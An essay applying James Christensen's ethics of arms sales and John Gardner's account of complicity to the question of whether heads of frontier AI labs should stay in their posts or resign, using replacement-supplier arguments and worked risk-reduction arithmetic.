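In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, James Christensen, a political philosopher at the University of Essex, considers arms sales that don't increase the buyer's power to hurt people, since another seller would have supplied the same weapons. He argues that such a sale can still harm the victims, who may reasonably take it to mean that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. His *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* explains that these harms add up, even though one sale only replaces another. If Britain makes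 a sale, the United States won't make the same one, but both countries can offer to sell, and each offer is a further insult.

People could feel something similar when a lab announces that its work might kill them and that it will continue. A second lab that says the same thing makes the feeling worse, even if it adds nothing to the danger. The harm is real but small compared with a catastrophe. Christensen assumes that the sales he discusses do no compensating good, and accepts that if they did, an insult alone wouldn't settle the matter. A leader who lowers the risk of extinction shouldn't resign to avoid giving offence.

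His distinction between two kinds of seller is more useful for judging lab leaders. A conditional seller sells only when the sale isn't expected to make things worse, while an unconditional seller would sell even if it were. Both may make the same sale, so an outsider has to consider what each would do in other circumstances. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if no competitor is close, which is some evidence that it builds conditionally. A lab that mentions its rivals only when asked to stop has given no such evidence.

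Christensen also separates what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given the evidence. Suppose an official approves a sale without finding out whether anyone else would make it, and it turns out somebody would have. The sale made no difference, but the official still seems to have acted wrongly by not checking. A lab leader who has never seriously looked into who would succeed them is in the same position.

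### What a careful supplier has to show

Christensen's other paper, *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, contains the closest parallel to the careful executive. It examines Britain's arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the civil war in Yemen, where Saudi airstrikes hit markets, schools and hospitals. British ministers said the sales gave them influence, which they used to encourage the Saudis to obey the laws of war. A further step in the argument is that another supplier would use such influence less well.

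He thinks that replacing a worse supplier can sometimes be right. In one example, a terrorist is running towards a crowded marketplace, and Chris could shoot him but has no gun. Anne and Ben can each throw Chris a gun, but both guns are so inaccurate that shooting would do more harm than good. If Anne doesn't throw hers, Ben will throw his, which is even less accurate. It seems permissible for Anne to throw hers, because fewer innocent people are likely to be hit.

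A lab leader who wants to use this defence must first identify what Christensen calls the backup supplier, which could be a deputy, someone the board would recruit, or a rival lab. The leader should study how the likely candidates have behaved. There may also be no adequate replacement, in which case the lab might carry on much as before or slow down.

Not knowing who would replace them doesn't help the leader's case. Since selling weapons to a brutal regime looks wrong to begin with, Christensen puts the burden of proof on the seller. If Britain knew that France would replace it and barely restrain the Saudis, Britain would only need to do slightly better than France. But if a stricter supplier such as Australia might take over, Britain has to do more, because its sales could be keeping the better supplier out.

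Suppose a lab leader who quits has a 70% chance of being replaced by someone whose caution would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 points, and a 30% chance of being replaced by someone whose caution would lower it by 3 points. On average, the successor would lower it by (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 3) = 1.25 points. A leader who considered only the more likely successor would think that lowering the risk by a little over half a point was enough to justify staying.

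Next, the leader has to count the costs of being there. Christensen lists four for Britain, and each has a rough equivalent at a lab:

- Britain may sell more cheaply than its rivals, so the Saudis can afford more weapons. A leader who is unusually good at raising money or recruiting researchers may help the lab build dangerous systems sooner.
- By selling, Britain gives up the chance to join other countries in pressing the remaining sellers to stop. A leader who stays gives up whatever chance a public exit had of setting off a slowdown, which the break-even example tried to measure.
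- The sales weaken a new treaty on the arms trade. A lab that makes an exception for itself may weaken the industry's young safety rules.
- Britain's willingness to do business emboldens the Saudis. Investors and rival labs may worry less about the danger when they see a frightened expert carry on.

Christensen says that Britain must at least do the "sufficient good", meaning enough to beat the backup supplier and also make up for these downsides. If the downsides of staying amount to 0.8 points in the example above, the leader has to lower the risk by more than 1.25 + 0.8 = 2.05 points. Someone only a little more careful than the likely successor would fall well short of that.

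People who defend staying seem most likely to overlook the last condition. Everyone has a duty to rescue people from severe harm when the sacrifice is reasonable, and those with more power to rescue have to do more. If Britain gains influence by selling weapons, it must keep using that influence until the sacrifice becomes unreasonable, even after it has done more good than its replacement would have. A leader who could lower the risk by 4 points with a reasonable sacrifice therefore can't stop at 2.1 points. A lab that could reasonably delay for six months hasn't done its duty by delaying for six weeks, even if its rivals wouldn't have delayed at all.

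Christensen thinks Britain failed these tests. The Saudis kept fighting a vicious war, so British influence was either illusory or wasted. A leader who stays to have influence should be able to name some decisions that would have gone differently without them, even though outsiders won't hear about all of these. Amodei could cite Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the delay to its next model.

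### Does it matter why the leader stays?

*Complicity and Causality* (2007), by the Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner, distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who contribute to a wrong that somebody else commits. If training a certain model is wrong, the chief executive who orders it is probably a principal, and a researcher who helps may be an accomplice. An accomplice's help doesn't have to be necessary. Someone who lends a burglar useful tools has contributed to the burglary, even if the burglar could have got in without them.

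On Gardner's account, resigning to avoid taking part in a wrong does not automatically clear a leader of blame. He believed that preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, whoever would commit them, and that failing to prevent one can make a person an accomplice. But he also thought people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than anybody else's. A chief executive can refuse to approve a training run much more easily than a former chief executive can stop it.

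Gardner applies this to the arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. The dealer treats his own deal and the one he displaced as cancelling out. Gardner objects that the dealer has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't for a competitor's. The dealer can justify his deals by pointing to worse ones he prevented, but only if preventing them was his reason for selling. Most dealers sell to make money, so they can't use this defence.

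Some lab leaders could have the same problem. If a leader would build frontier AI anyway, because the work is fascinating and pays extremely well, then keeping out someone worse is only a lucky accident. Most people have mixed motives, but we can check which ones drive a leader by asking whether they would hand over to someone more careful who was willing to take the job, and whether they would stop if their rivals stopped. Joseph Rotblat passed a test like the second when he left the bomb project.

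A consequentialist could reply that a leader's motives don't matter to the public. If a greedy chief executive makes extinction less likely than a successor would, everyone is safer if the greedy one stays. This seems like a good reason not to push that leader out, but it doesn't make the leader admirable. And a person who stays for money will probably stop being careful once care becomes too expensive.

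### Permission, blame and duty

People who argue about whether lab leaders should quit often confuse three judgements. An act is permitted if doing it isn't wrong. A person is blameless if nobody can fairly hold the act against them, which depends on what they knew and why they did it. A person has a duty to stay only if leaving would be wrong. The table shows how one of these judgements can be true when another is false.

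| A leader who stays and... | Is staying permitted? | Is the leader blameless? | Is there a duty to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowers the risk a lot, and stays for that reason | Yes, on most views | Yes, if they use their influence fully | Perhaps, if the cost to them is reasonable |
| lowers the risk, but stays for the money | Yes, judging by consequences; no, for Gardner | No | Perhaps, since a bad motive doesn't cancel a duty |
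| has good evidence of a worse successor, but is wrong | Yes, given the evidence; no, given the facts | Yes | Not given the facts |
| never checked who would take over, but happens to be right | Yes, given the facts | No | Perhaps |
| believes, like George, that nobody should do this work | Utilitarians would say yes; Williams would probably say no | Hard to say | Utilitarians would say yes; Williams would say no |

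The replacement argument supports the first judgement better than the third. If staying makes everyone safer, it's difficult to identify anyone it wrongs, and even Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. But it takes a further argument to show that a leader who leaves has done something wrong. A strict utilitarian has one, because on that view people must always do whatever is best. Others need something like Christensen's duty of rescue, which no longer applies when it demands an unreasonable sacrifice from the rescuer.

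Most heads of frontier labs are already rich, so losing money is a reasonable sacrifice for them. Exhaustion is too, compared with the deaths of eight billion people. Having to spend one's life on work one believes is deeply wrong is a more serious sacrifice, and Williams wouldn't have treated it as just another factor to weigh. But his view is harder to defend when the stakes are very large. According to 80,000 Hours, most ethicists would let someone break even the rule against killing to save 100,000 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average.

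If a leader could be sure of that single point, they would probably have a duty to stay, and a reason like George's would probably not be enough to excuse them. But no leader can be sure. The figure of 80 million lives saved by staying depends on a guess about a successor who hasn't started the job, and a slightly different guess would mean that leaving saves that many instead. Because it's so unclear whether staying helps or harms, it's hard to accuse a leader of wrongdoing for either choice if they have looked at the evidence honestly. It's easier to blame a leader who stays and does little with the position.

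A leader who resigns still has a duty of rescue. The duty requires less of them because they can no longer order a pause. But they can still tell officials and the public what frightened them, which is a small sacrifice for someone who has already given up the job.
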